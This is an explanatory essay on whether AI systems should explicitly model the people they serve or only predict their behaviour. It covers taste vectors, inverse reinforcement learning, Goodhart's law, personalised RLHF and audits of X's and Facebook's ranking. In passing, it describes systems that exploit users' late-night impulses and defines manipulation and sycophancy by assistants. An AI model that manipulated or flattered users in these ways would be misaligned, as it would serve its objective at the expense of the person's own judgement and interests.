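# Should aligned AI systems explicitly represent the people they serve, or only predict their behaviour?

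## What it means to represent a person and what it means to predict one

User modelling is the branch of computer science that studies how programs can hold and use information about the people they serve. Much of its vocabulary comes from work in the 1980s on programs that conversed in ordinary language. The same question now arises for recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products a person sees, and for assistants built on large language models, which produce text by predicting the next word.

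Designers can give an AI system a description of each person it serves, covering their tastes, goals, beliefs and typical mistakes. Or they can train it on records of what people have done, so that it predicts what a person will do or approve next without representing why. The choice matters for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values, because a correct prediction of what someone will do may differ from a correct description of what they want.

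*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) connects the choice to two research cultures. Behavioural scientists collect data to test and improve theories of the mind. Machine learning engineers collect large amounts of data to predict what people will do, mostly without using those theories.

### User models and behaviour predictors

An explicit user model is a separate part of a system that stands for a person and that other parts consult. It can be a vector (a list of numbers), a written profile, or a set of goals and biases. *Distinguishing User Models from Discourse Models* (Wahlster, 1988) defines the user model in a dialogue program as a store of explicit assumptions about any aspect of the user that may matter to the conversation, and this definition still fits. Another component adds, updates and deletes entries, keeps them consistent and supplies them to the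 rest of the program.

Wahlster did not count a program as having a user model merely because it contains facts about a person. A company database might list Mr Jones's age as 32 and his bonus as 40. If Jones asks for his bonus, the program answers "40". It has used information about its user, but it has no user model in Wahlster's sense, even if it also has a rule for working out Jones's status from his age and bonus. A tutoring program that tracks a student's beliefs does have one. When a student names San Francisco as the capital of California, the program records that belief, deletes it once the student accepts the correction, and later records the belief that the capital is Sacramento.

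A behaviour predictor is a model trained only to forecast what a person will do, say or approve next, given what came before. The social network X runs one for its For You feed. In the code and notes that X (2026) published, a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, takes in a user's record of likes, replies and shares, along with a set of candidate posts. For each post, it outputs the probabilities of fifteen actions, including liking the post, replying to it, reporting it and muting its author. X's engineers removed every hand-engineered feature, so the network must learn any regularities it uses from the user's record.

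### The late-night viewer

A woman uses a video service most evenings. After 11 pm the home page shows her short clips and a lecture, and she picks the clips on 8 evenings out of 10. When a friend asks, she says she would rather watch lectures.

A behaviour predictor uses her viewing history and the hour to compute a probability of 0.8 that she will pick the clips. That number doesn't exist in the system until the predictor runs. The only information the service stores about her in particular is her viewing log, which is read by a network that is the same for every user.

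A latent factor model gives each person and each item a short vector and predicts the person's response from the two vectors. Matrix factorization, the standard version, finds these vectors by approximating a large table of ratings with the product of two smaller ones. The model might give the viewer the vector (0.9, −0.3), which places her near people with similar records and near the videos those people watched. Neither number has a label, and in the basic version her vector doesn't change with the time of day.

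A cognitive model describes how a person's goals, beliefs and mental limits produce behaviour. For the viewer, it would store a preference for lectures and an impulse to watch clips that wins out on 8 out of 10 late evenings. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a model of this type for people who scroll through a feed. Each item has one value for the user's impulsive self and another for their forward-looking self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the forward-looking self decides whether to stay, weighing what further scrolling is likely to bring, including the items that impulse will make the user watch. Kleinberg and his co-authors treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual ones.

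All three approaches can yield the same forecast for tomorrow night, but they contain different information and treat her remark to the friend differently. A cognitive model can represent the remark, while a predictor can use it only if it is in the predictor's data and improves its forecasts.

### Rewards, policies and planners

The terms for separating what the viewer wants from what she does come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act in ways that earn a numerical reward. A reward function describes what an agent wants by giving a numerical score to each outcome or action. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation.

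Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as R(s, a), the score for taking action a in state s. Their policies assign a probability to every action in every state. An agent that follows a policy passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and collects the return

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy makes the expected return as large as possible.

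The viewer's policy in the state "after 11 pm" is to watch clips with probability 0.8 and the lecture with probability 0.2. Anyone with her viewing log can estimate this policy, but no log contains her reward function.

A planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats the planner as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The pair (p, R) then defines the person, but an observer sees only the policy it produces.

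Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works in the opposite direction, inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem formally and assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Many later methods allow for noise by assuming that the person picks better options more often than worse ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls any assumption about how behaviour depends on reward a behavioural model. Different behavioural models can lead to different inferred rewards from the same behaviour. A method that assumes the viewer mostly picks what she values will score clips higher, while one that allows for a late-night impulse can fit the same ten evenings with a higher score for lectures.

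Skalse and Abate point out that an engineer who wants a machine to copy a demonstrator can use any reward function that makes the copying work, even if it doesn't match the demonstrator's intentions. The reward function does have to match those intentions if the engineer wants to learn from it what the person prefers.

"Prefers" can mean more than one thing. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay on the safety of advanced AI, similarly distinguishes what people want upon reflection from the procedures used as proxies for it, such as asking whether they approve. In this sense, the viewer's remark about lectures is only evidence of her preference, as her clicks are, since she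 may be describing the person she would like to be.

### How explicit is explicit?

Researchers have long disagreed about how far a system must separate its knowledge of the user from its other knowledge to count as having a user model. Schreck (2003), in *User Modeling*, presents two definitions from 1989. Finin's covers any knowledge about the user that the system uses, "either explicitly or implicitly encoded". Wahlster and Kobsa's requires that the system be able to separate its assumptions about the user from the rest of its knowledge. Almost any behaviour predictor that draws on a person's history has a user model under Finin's definition, but the stricter definition excludes a predictor whose knowledge of the person is spread through its network.

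X's feed has elements of both kinds. Its ranking stage is a behaviour predictor. An earlier stage finds posts from accounts the user does not follow by encoding the user's features and history as a vector and comparing it with vectors for posts. That vector meets the definition of an explicit user model because it represents the user and another part of the system uses it, although nobody wrote it and its entries have no names. A predictor without such a vector may still form a hidden model of the person, such as a pattern of internal activity that tracks the user's age, if the pattern improves its forecasts.

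Written profiles are much easier to read. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) describes a video platform where a language model writes a short description of the interest behind each cluster of videos in a user's recent history. When the platform surveyed thousands of users in the United States, over 80% said the description matched their watch history very or extremely closely, and 71% expressed a strong interest in more videos on the topic. For the late-night viewer, such a system might write "short comedy clips", which would accurately summarise what she watches late in the evening but leave open whether she wants more of it.

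*From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the profiles that platforms hide in vectors and network weights with profiles that assistants can keep in ordinary language, where users can inspect them and correct them in conversation. The paper also proposes letting people state temporary goals, exclusions and limits as well as stable traits. The viewer could then write that she wants no clips after 11 pm on weekdays, which is an instruction about how to treat her rather than a description of her habits.

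Models of people differ in how much they assume about the person, as well as in how readable they are. In a 2019 paper on human-robot interaction (HRI), *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues compared three designs for a simulated robot car that has to merge near a human driver. The design that assumes least learns only how to drive and has no model of the human driver. The second trains a neural network to forecast the human driver's movements. The design that assumes most treats the human driver as maximising a reward function, with terms such as forward progress and distance from other cars, and learns how much weight the driver gives to each.

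### Representing and optimising

What a system represents is one question, and what its designers train or set it to optimise is another. X's code puts the two in different places. The transformer supplies probabilities. A separate step multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

X's feed algorithm gives positive weights to likes and reposts and negative weights to blocks and reports. These weights reflect what X wants from its feed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) noted that X did not disclose them in its January release.

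Suppose a predictor gives the late-night viewer a 0.8 probability of watching the clips and a 0.2 probability of watching the lecture. If both carry a weight of 1, the clips score 0.8 and come first. If the designers decide that a watched lecture is worth five watched clips, the lecture scores 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 and comes first with the same forecast.

A cognitive model does not determine the system's objective either. A service that holds a record of the viewer's preference and her impulse could use it to put lectures at the top of the page after 11 pm, or to show her its most tempting clips when she is least likely to resist them.

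A benevolent objective doesn't guarantee a sound representation either. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of scrolling, the platform's only objective is its users' welfare, but it can still make poor choices if it treats whatever they do as what they prefer. Liu and colleagues argue that even a system that parsed every instruction correctly would need a rule for whether to serve a person's immediate attraction, explicit instructions, inferred well-being or earlier commitments.

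### Goodhart's law

No instrument measures the viewer's welfare directly, so a designer has to optimise a proxy, such as clicks, viewing time or approval. The standard warning about such proxies is Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski and colleagues illustrate it with exams. Marks normally correlate with knowledge of the subject, but students under enough pressure to score well may cheat, which raises their marks without increasing their knowledge.

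They also tested how often the effect occurs in small simulated decision problems. They drew a true reward function and a series of proxies at growing distances from it, then optimised each proxy under increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) looks for the conditions that make it severe, using the simplest possible model:

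M = G + ξ

Here M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If ξ follows a normal distribution, the law holds only in a very weak form. If very large discrepancies are more common than in a normal distribution, maximising M can harm G, because the highest values of M may come more from the discrepancy than from the goal.

The viewer's clicks fit this description. They carry some information about what she values, since she rarely clicks on videos that bore her. But a system that searches millions of videos for those she is most likely to click after 11 pm may pick the ones that appeal most to her impulses. The law applies to explicit user models too. A reward function that IRL has inferred with some error is also a proxy, and maximising it hard enough can cause the same problem.

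### Four positions

Four answers to the design question recur in the literature:

- Learn a vector of tastes for each person, and predict responses by combining it with a vector for each item.
- Model the person as an agent with goals, beliefs and biases, and use that model to work out what she wants from what she does.
- Train a large model to predict behaviour directly from past behaviour, and leave out any separate account of the person.
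- Keep models of people out of the system as far as possible, and give it tasks that its designers can specify without reference to human psychology.

The last position rules out more than explicit profiles. *Thoughts on Human Models*, which urges more research in this direction, uses "human model" to include a predictor of whether people will say yes or no to a proposed outcome.

Advocates of these positions disagree about how much of a person's preferences anyone can recover from behaviour. One obstacle is partial identifiability, which means that even unlimited data leave several reward functions possible. Another is misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed planner and the way people really choose. Advocates also disagree about transfer, which is how well a model fitted in one setting works in another. The figure of 0.8 describes the viewer on the present home page, and it may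 change if the page is redesigned or the viewer takes a job with early starts.

The remaining two disputes are about the person's relationship to the system. The first is whether she can read what the system holds about her and change what it does by correcting it. The second is which design makes manipulation more likely. Manipulation here means influencing a person's beliefs, wants or choices in a way that serves the system's objective and bypasses the person's judgement. For conversational assistants, the second dispute also covers sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

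## The case for learning a vector of tastes for each person

The main argument for taste vectors is that they supplement one person's record, which is usually too thin to learn much from, with the records of many others. A viewer who has rated six films has given no opinion on thousands of others, but other people have rated the same six, and what else they liked is evidence about what she will like. A latent factor model condenses this evidence into a few numbers per person, and nobody has to decide beforehand which traits matter.

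In an older approach, used by the internet radio service Pandora, trained analysts scored every song on hundreds of musical characteristics. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) described latent factors as a computerised alternative to those scores. The computer finds the factors in users' ratings, so the same method works for films, songs or groceries, and can pick up qualities that nobody thought to score.

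### From a table of ratings to two sets of vectors

In 2006 the DVD rental company Netflix released more than 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that about 500,000 customers had given to some 17,000 films. It offered $1 million to the first team to predict ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. A table with a row for each customer and a column for each film would have about 8.5 billion cells. The released ratings fill little more than 1% of them, and the task is to predict the rest.

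The simplest prediction uses averages. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the mean rating over all films is 3.7 stars. *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than the average film, and a viewer called Joe tends to give 0.3 stars less than the average viewer. The estimate for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is therefore 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. The adjustments for the film and the viewer are called the item bias and the user bias.

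Biases alone would rank the films in the same order for everyone, since Joe's −0.3 lowers all his predictions equally. All the personalisation comes from a further term. The model gives each user u a vector pᵤ and each item i a vector qᵢ of the same length, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. If Joe's vector were (0.8, −0.5) and the vector for *Titanic* were (−0.5, 0.4), the product would be −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6, and the prediction would fall to 3.3 stars. The full formula is

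predicted rating = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + pᵤ · qᵢ

where μ is the mean and bᵤ and bᵢ are the biases.

The system has to find the biases and vectors from the ratings. It looks for the values that minimise

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ(‖pᵤ‖² + ‖qᵢ‖² + bᵤ² + bᵢ²)

using only the cells that contain a rating. The first part measures how badly the model fits. The second is a penalty on large values, whose strength λ the designers choose by checking predictions on ratings they have held back. Without the penalty, a model with 20 numbers for each person could match six ratings perfectly and still make wild predictions about every other film.

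One common way to do the fitting starts from rough guesses and goes through the ratings one at a time. For each rating, the program computes the error e and then adjusts both vectors by a small step γ:

qᵢ ← qᵢ + γ(e pᵤ − λqᵢ)

pᵤ ← pᵤ + γ(e qᵢ − λpᵤ)

If Joe liked a film more than predicted, the algorithm adjusts his vector and the film's to increase their product, while the λ terms pull both vectors towards zero. Another method fixes all the item vectors, so that finding each user's vector becomes an ordinary regression. It then fixes the user vectors, solves for the item vectors, and repeats. With 20 numbers per vector, the Netflix table shrinks to about 10 million numbers.

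### Why pooling helps people with few ratings

Once the model has learned item vectors from other people's ratings, it needs to estimate only a newcomer's bias and her short vector. Each film she rates helps predict her ratings of every film with a similar vector.

The penalty also makes the model treat her as average at first and move away from that gradually as she rates more films. Suppose the model has one dimension, every film she rates has the value 1, and she rates each of them one star above what the biases predict. If the designers apply the penalty once per person and set λ to 2, the best value for her after n ratings is n/(n + 2), which is 0.33 after one rating, 0.75 after six and 0.9 after eighteen.

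A vector of tastes learned from ratings can't personalise recommendations for somebody who hasn't rated anything. Koren and colleagues call this the cold start problem and concede that hand-built profiles handle it better. They address it by adding vectors for other information, such as a customer's age group or what they have browsed or bought.

The Netflix contest gave strong evidence that the approach predicts well. Netflix's own system had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 0.9514 stars, and the grand prize required lowering it to 0.8563. By 2008, a joint entry that included Koren, Bell and Volinsky had improved on Netflix's system by 9.46%. Their winning entries combined more than 100 sets of predictions, most of them from factor models. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) describes part of the combined solution that won the grand prize. Some of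 the gain came from letting a user's bias and vector change over time, since a fan of thrillers may prefer crime dramas a year later. Generative recommenders go further and treat the user's whole history as a sequence.

### Why the separate numbers have no fixed meaning

Koren and his co-authors plotted films by the first two factors. Lowbrow comedies and horror films lay at one end of the first axis, and serious dramas and films with strong female leads lay at the other. But the mathematics alone doesn't justify treating the first number in a customer's vector as a measure of their taste for serious drama. That interpretation also requires a choice about where to draw the axes.

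A user with the vector (2, 1) and an item with the vector (1, 3) have the product 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. We can change the whole model by adding the first number to the second in every user vector and subtracting the second number from the first in every item vector. The user becomes (2, 3) and the item becomes (−2, 3). The item's first number has changed from positive to negative, but the product is still −4 + 9 = 5. The product also stays the same for every other pair, so ratings cannot be used to tell the two models apart.

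The rule is one case of a general fact. If P is the table of user vectors and Q the table of item vectors, then for any invertible matrix M

PQ = (PM)(M⁻¹Q)

so a designer can slip M and its inverse between the two tables without changing a prediction.

The penalty removes some of this freedom because, across the whole table, it rules out changes that make the vectors longer overall. In the example, the squared entries of the two original vectors add up to 15, and those of the altered vectors add up to 26. But the penalty does not rule out rotations, which leave every length unchanged. Turning both original vectors by 90 degrees gives (−1, 2) and (−3, 1), whose product is still 3 + 2 = 5 and whose squared entries still add up to 15. The late-night viewer's vector of (0.9, −0.3) could equally be (0.3, 0.9), if all the other vectors turned with it.

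Rotation does not affect recommendations, which depend only on the products of the vectors. It also preserves the distances between people, so it still makes sense to call two viewers similar. But anyone who wants to name a dimension, or let the viewer edit one, must first fix the axes by some convention. The usual choice is to rotate them until the first captures as much of the variation as possible.

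### Finding notes that opposed groups both call helpful

A recommender uses the product of the two vectors to give people more of what suits them. X uses the same equation for nearly the opposite purpose in Community Notes, its crowd-sourced fact-checking system. Users write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A simple vote would favour notes that please the larger camp. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's first name, instead model each rating as

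average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Each viewpoint is a single number that the model infers from the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. The system then scores the note by its own term, which is the helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency don't explain. Under the 2022 rule, a score of at least 0.40 made a note "currently rated helpful", which allowed X to show it beneath the post. A score of −0.08 or lower made it "not helpful", and notes in between needed more ratings.

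The penalty does much of the work here. Wojcik and his co-authors set it at 0.15 for the helpfulness and leniency terms and 0.03 for the viewpoints, so the model explains ratings by viewpoint wherever it can. Suppose that the average rating is 0.5, that raters fall into two camps with viewpoints +1 and −1, and that none is unusually lenient:

- If the +1 camp rates a note 1 and the other camp rates it 0, a note viewpoint of 0.5 explains everything and the note's helpfulness is 0.
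- If both camps rate it 1, viewpoint can't explain the agreement, because it would push the two predictions in opposite directions. With many ratings, helpfulness rises to nearly 0.5 and the note passes.
- If only the +1 camp has rated it, and everyone gave it 1, either term could supply the missing 0.5. The cheapest split under the penalty gives viewpoint five times as much as helpfulness, which leaves helpfulness at about 0.08, far below the threshold.

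After a first run, the system drops people who wrote poorly rated notes and raters whose early ratings too often disagreed with the provisional results, then fits the model again.

Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter (now X) tested the results in surveys of the site's users. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by this type of model were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by a supermajority vote, the reduction was 22%. The team used that survey to select its algorithm, so the 26% reduction in a new survey in April 2022 is a safer estimate of the model's effect. In the December survey, Republicans rated the model's notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than the baselines' notes, and Democrats rated them about 3 points more helpful. In a separate experiment on the live site, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely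 to like or retweet the posts.

A single number describes a person's viewpoint only crudely. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million public ratings, allowing it more dimensions. On a later set of ratings, adding a second dimension reduced the error on held-back ratings from 0.3085 to 0.2899, while adding a third reduced it only to 0.2892. They interpret the first dimension as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings and little political division, X had published 71.5% of those that also united people on the second dimension, but 11.7% of those that divided people most on it.

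Adding the second axis to X's model would not by itself get those notes shown, because their helpfulness scores are low in both versions. Someone would also have to decide whether a note needs to bridge both divides or just one.

Their study also shows the rotation problem in real data. Andreou and Sirivianos learned raters' positions from eight topics and used them to predict ratings of notes about COVID and Ukraine, which the model had not seen. The second dimension improved those predictions considerably, so it captures something about the raters that holds across topics. But it correlated equally weakly with both axes of the main model, at 0.26 in absolute value. The two dimensions are well supported as a pair, but there is less evidence for calling one of them "institutional trust".

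### Vectors for language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem of disagreement. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to score the ones they prefer more highly. Most versions use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

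1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%.

Ordinary RLHF learns one set of scores for everyone. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that can't tell users apart can always give the majority's answer, which disappoints 49% of users, or alternate, which disappoints everyone about half the time.

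*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that gives the reward model a vector for the user as an extra input. An encoder network takes a few of the user's past comparisons and outputs a range of plausible vectors. The reward model then scores each response using a vector from that range. Training adjusts both networks to predict the user's other choices, with a penalty that keeps the vectors close to a common starting distribution. The range also measures uncertainty about the user's tastes, so the system can pick the questions that would reduce it most.

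Three groups then proposed a simpler design within weeks of each other in 2025, and it is almost matrix factorization again. A shared network scores every response on a handful of learned qualities, and each user has a vector of weights on those qualities:

reward for user u = Σ (user's weight on quality j × response's score on quality j)

For a new user, the system keeps the network fixed and fits only the weights, using ordinary logistic regression. The proposals came from Barreto's group at Google DeepMind; Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), who introduced PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*; and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*.

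| Method | What it learns a new user's vector from | Users in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational preference learning (Poddar and colleagues) | A few comparisons, read by an encoder | Four simulated types | Predicted 61.5% of choices, against 53.5% for one shared model |
| Reward features (Barreto and colleagues) | 10 comparisons | 500 simulated users | Predicted about 70% of choices |
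| PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 15 comparisons | 28 volunteers | Volunteers preferred its responses to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time |
| LoRe (Bose and colleagues) | About 4 comparisons | 643 people from the PRISM dataset | Predicted 71.0% of choices, against 61.0% for one shared model |

The LoRe result is the best evidence that pooling works for real people, since four comparisons are far too few to train a reward model for one person. PRISM contains the preferences of 1,500 participants from 75 countries in live conversations with language models. LoRe's advantage was smaller when Bose and his co-authors tested it on paid annotators' comparisons of Reddit post summaries, where it predicted 66.7% of new users' choices and a shared model predicted 64.3%. The PReF trial was small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 57.4% to 76.6%.

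Barreto and colleagues proved a bound on such a model's error that shrinks to zero if developers recruit more raters, but not if they only collect more comparisons from the same raters. They also fitted personal weights to qualities that a model had learned without data on which rater made which choice. The personalised model did no better than one with no personalisation, so pooling raters' choices helps only if the system keeps track of who made each one while it learns.

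It's less clear whether the simple weighted sum beats the encoder. In the PRISM test, variational preference learning predicted 58.2% of new users' choices, fewer than the shared model. With simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues found that it matched PReF after five answers but was five percentage points behind after twenty. The researchers who ran each comparison had also designed the competing method.

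Shenfeld and his co-authors also compared inferring a person's tastes with asking the person to state them. PRISM participants had written their own instructions for how a model should treat them. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, and PReF's responses did so 80.2% of the time after ten comparisons. However, language models playing the participants judged the responses, and PReF had learned from the same kind of simulated choices, which may have favoured it.

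This method also has the ambiguity of matrix factorization. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their vectors could grow very large during training, traced this to the invertible matrix, and added a penalty on the user weights to prevent it. They then rotated the axes to capture the most variation and asked GPT-4 to label them. Labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" resembled the traits they had built into their simulated users.

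If the qualities are fixed in advance, the vectors can't be rotated, because each weight belongs to a specific quality. The robotics paper *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives the robot a list of candidate features of a task, and the robot learns how much the person cares about each. The person's teaching may leave some of those weights undetermined, so the method detects the neglected features and directs the person's attention to them in later questions.

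### What the vector records

A taste vector is a compact record of how a person responds, and its defenders rarely claim it is more than that. Koren and colleagues acknowledged that factors unrelated to preference can cause a single event, such as one viewing of a programme. They gave more weight to events that recur, reasoning that repetition is more likely to reflect the user's opinion. This works for accidents, such as a child borrowing the remote control. But the late-night viewer's choice of clips also recurs, so the same rule would raise the system's confidence that she likes them.

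The personalised reward models share this assumption. The Bradley–Terry model allows for random slips, but a mistake that a person makes every time will appear in the fitted weights as a taste. Poddar and colleagues say they are concerned with disagreement between people whose preferences may all be rational, rather than with irrationality. They add that others could combine their method with a different account of how people choose.

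The circumstances in which people respond can also shape the vectors. Andreou and Sirivianos cite work by Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) on legislative votes. When parties are strongly polarised, a single dimension can fit the votes well even if legislators differ on several issues. Similarly, a home page that offers mostly clips and one lecture could make its viewers' tastes appear to vary along fewer dimensions than they do.

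A second viewer could have a record identical to the first one's but be happy to end the day with clips. Once the item vectors are fixed, the penalised fit has exactly one solution for each record, so both women get the same vector and the same home page. More ratings from other people would make the item vectors more accurate, but the two women would still get identical vectors. To distinguish them, the system would need other evidence, such as the first viewer's remark to her friend, and a model that can represent that evidence.

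## The case for modelling people's goals, beliefs and mistakes

Advocates of cognitive models want systems that can tell the two late-night viewers apart. A system with such a model can infer the goal behind a choice and serve that goal even when the choice was a mistake.

### Inversion problems

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks to match. It keeps milk in stock and finds new foods the owner likes. But the owner can't resist Doritos and used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records that the owner finishes every bag, so it orders larger bags, and then more of them. It correctly predicts what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

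In the story, the manufacturer profits only if customers stay happy with the pantry, but its data show what they eat rather than what they prefer. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this an inversion problem. The designer's real goal depends on a mental state that the data do not record, so someone has to infer that state from behaviour.

They compare the task to sonar. A submarine commander can't see the surrounding ocean and has only the times at which echoes return. To turn those times into distances, she needs to know how fast sound travels in the water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. If she has the speed wrong, collecting more echoes won't correct her distances. Similarly, more data on eating would improve the pantry's forecasts but would not reveal which snacks the owner regrets.

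The problem also arises when engineers automate expert judgement. An algorithm that reads X-rays usually learns from radiologists' diagnoses, including those made when they were tired, and radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no such algorithm that allowed for fatigue, and the training data typically did not include the hours a radiologist had worked. Recording the hours would make it easier to predict what a tired radiologist will say. But to get the radiologist's best judgement, the engineers would have to have the model predict what the same person would say at the start of a shift, which assumes that fatigue causes errors.

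Kleinberg and colleagues suggest two sources of evidence for such theories. One is a survey of a small sample of users. If 50-year-olds in the sample regret their Doritos and 18-year-old athletes don't, the pantry can apply that pattern to millions of similar customers. The other is a comparison between actions that people take with different amounts of thought, such as clicking on an article and commenting on it. This shows how behaviour changes as people deliberate more, but designers still need a theory to estimate what people would do if they deliberated more than they do in any recorded action. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that most psychological theories predict the direction of an effect rather than its size, and in 2023 they knew of no formal method for combining such theories with machine learning.

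### An audit of Facebook

Two of the four, Ludwig and Mullainathan, had already looked for an inversion problem on a real platform, working with Agan and Davenport. *Automating Automaticity* (2023) compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks posts by a user's friends and learns from quick reactions while scrolling. People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from a choice that users say they make more carefully. If haste makes people favour their own group more than they would on reflection, News Feed should show more of that bias.

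The researchers recruited 662 Facebook users in the United States, who shared their screens in video interviews. Among the first 60 items in each feed, an interviewer noted the position of every post by a person and the apparent race of its author. The user rated how much they wanted to see each of these posts, from 1 ("can skip") to 7. The researchers did not tell the users or the interviewers that the study was about race.

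Users gave similar ratings to posts by friends of their own race and posts by other friends. But among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed placed those by friends of the same race 1.19 positions higher on average. The team repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, and found a gap of 1.11 positions. It detected no gap in People You May Know in either country. The team could rule out a gap larger than about 0.19 positions in the United States, but with the smaller Indian sample it could have missed a gap of up to 0.84 positions.

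The two algorithms differ in more than how hurried their users are, and Agan and her co-authors could not inspect either one. They also asked a different question about suggested friends, which was how familiar each person was. To isolate the effect of haste, they ran an experiment in which 981 people chose films recommended by strangers. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested a race and gender. People in a hurry favoured recommenders from their own group by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for people with plenty of time. A recommender trained on the hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, while one trained on the unhurried choices ranked them about 1 place higher.

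A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave weaker support. The hurried participants showed no more favouritism than the others, although the recommender trained on their choices again had the larger gap, 3.3 places compared with 1.9 for the recommender trained on the others' choices. The audit is good evidence that News Feed's rankings depart from what users say they want, but there is less evidence that haste is the cause.

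Agan and colleagues propose a correction that needs only a small survey. A platform would collect ratings for some posts, train a model to predict the difference between how much people want a post and how often they engage with it, and adjust all its rankings by that prediction. This method assumes that the ratings accurately measure what people want.

### Working back from choices to values

Inverse planning is a general method for inferring values from choices. It starts with a rule for how values produce choices. The usual rule is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person picks option a with probability proportional to

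exp(β × V(a))

where V(a) is the option's value to the person and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. If β is 0, the choice is random. If β is very large, the person almost always takes the best option. With two options and β = 1, the rule is the Bradley–Terry model used in RLHF. For a task with many steps, V(a) is the value of the best plan that begins with a, so the system has to solve the person's planning problem for every goal it considers.

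Bayes' rule then runs the inference backwards:

P(values | choices) ∝ P(choices | values) × P(values)

The last term is how plausible the values seemed beforehand. Suppose a system starts with two equally likely possibilities about the late-night viewer: clips are worth 1 more to her than lectures, or lectures are worth 1 more than clips. With β = 1, she would pick her preferred option 73% of the time. Each evening of clips then multiplies the odds that she prefers clips by about 2.7, and each evening with a lecture divides them by the same factor. After eight evenings of clips and two of lectures, the odds are about 400 to 1 that she prefers clips.

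The model can also include an impulse that raises the pull of clips by 2 after 11 pm without making them worth any more to her. If she prefers lectures, she will then pick clips on 73% of late evenings, and if she prefers clips, she will pick them on 95%. Her actual record of 80% fits a preference for lectures better, and the odds become about 4 to 1 in favour of it.

Treating her as more error-prone in general, by lowering β, would weaken the evidence for clips but never turn it into evidence for lectures. At β = 0.5 the odds for clips are about 20 to 1 instead of 400 to 1, and at β = 0 they are even. Her record can favour lectures only if the system assumes a direction for her mistakes, and the result is sensitive to the size of the impulse it assumes. If the impulse adds 1 instead of 2, the odds are about 5 to 1 for clips. The system would need other evidence to estimate the impulse, such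 as her choices earlier in the evening or her remark to her friend.

### False beliefs and limited attention

People also choose badly because they are misinformed. Suppose that after 11 pm a short lecture is worth 2 to the viewer, a long one −1 and clips 0. Tonight's lecture is short, but she thinks it is 90% likely to be long. Given her beliefs, its expected value is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.7, so with β = 1 she picks clips about two times in three. A system that assumes she knows the length will infer that she prefers clips to short lectures, but one that represents her belief can show her the running time.

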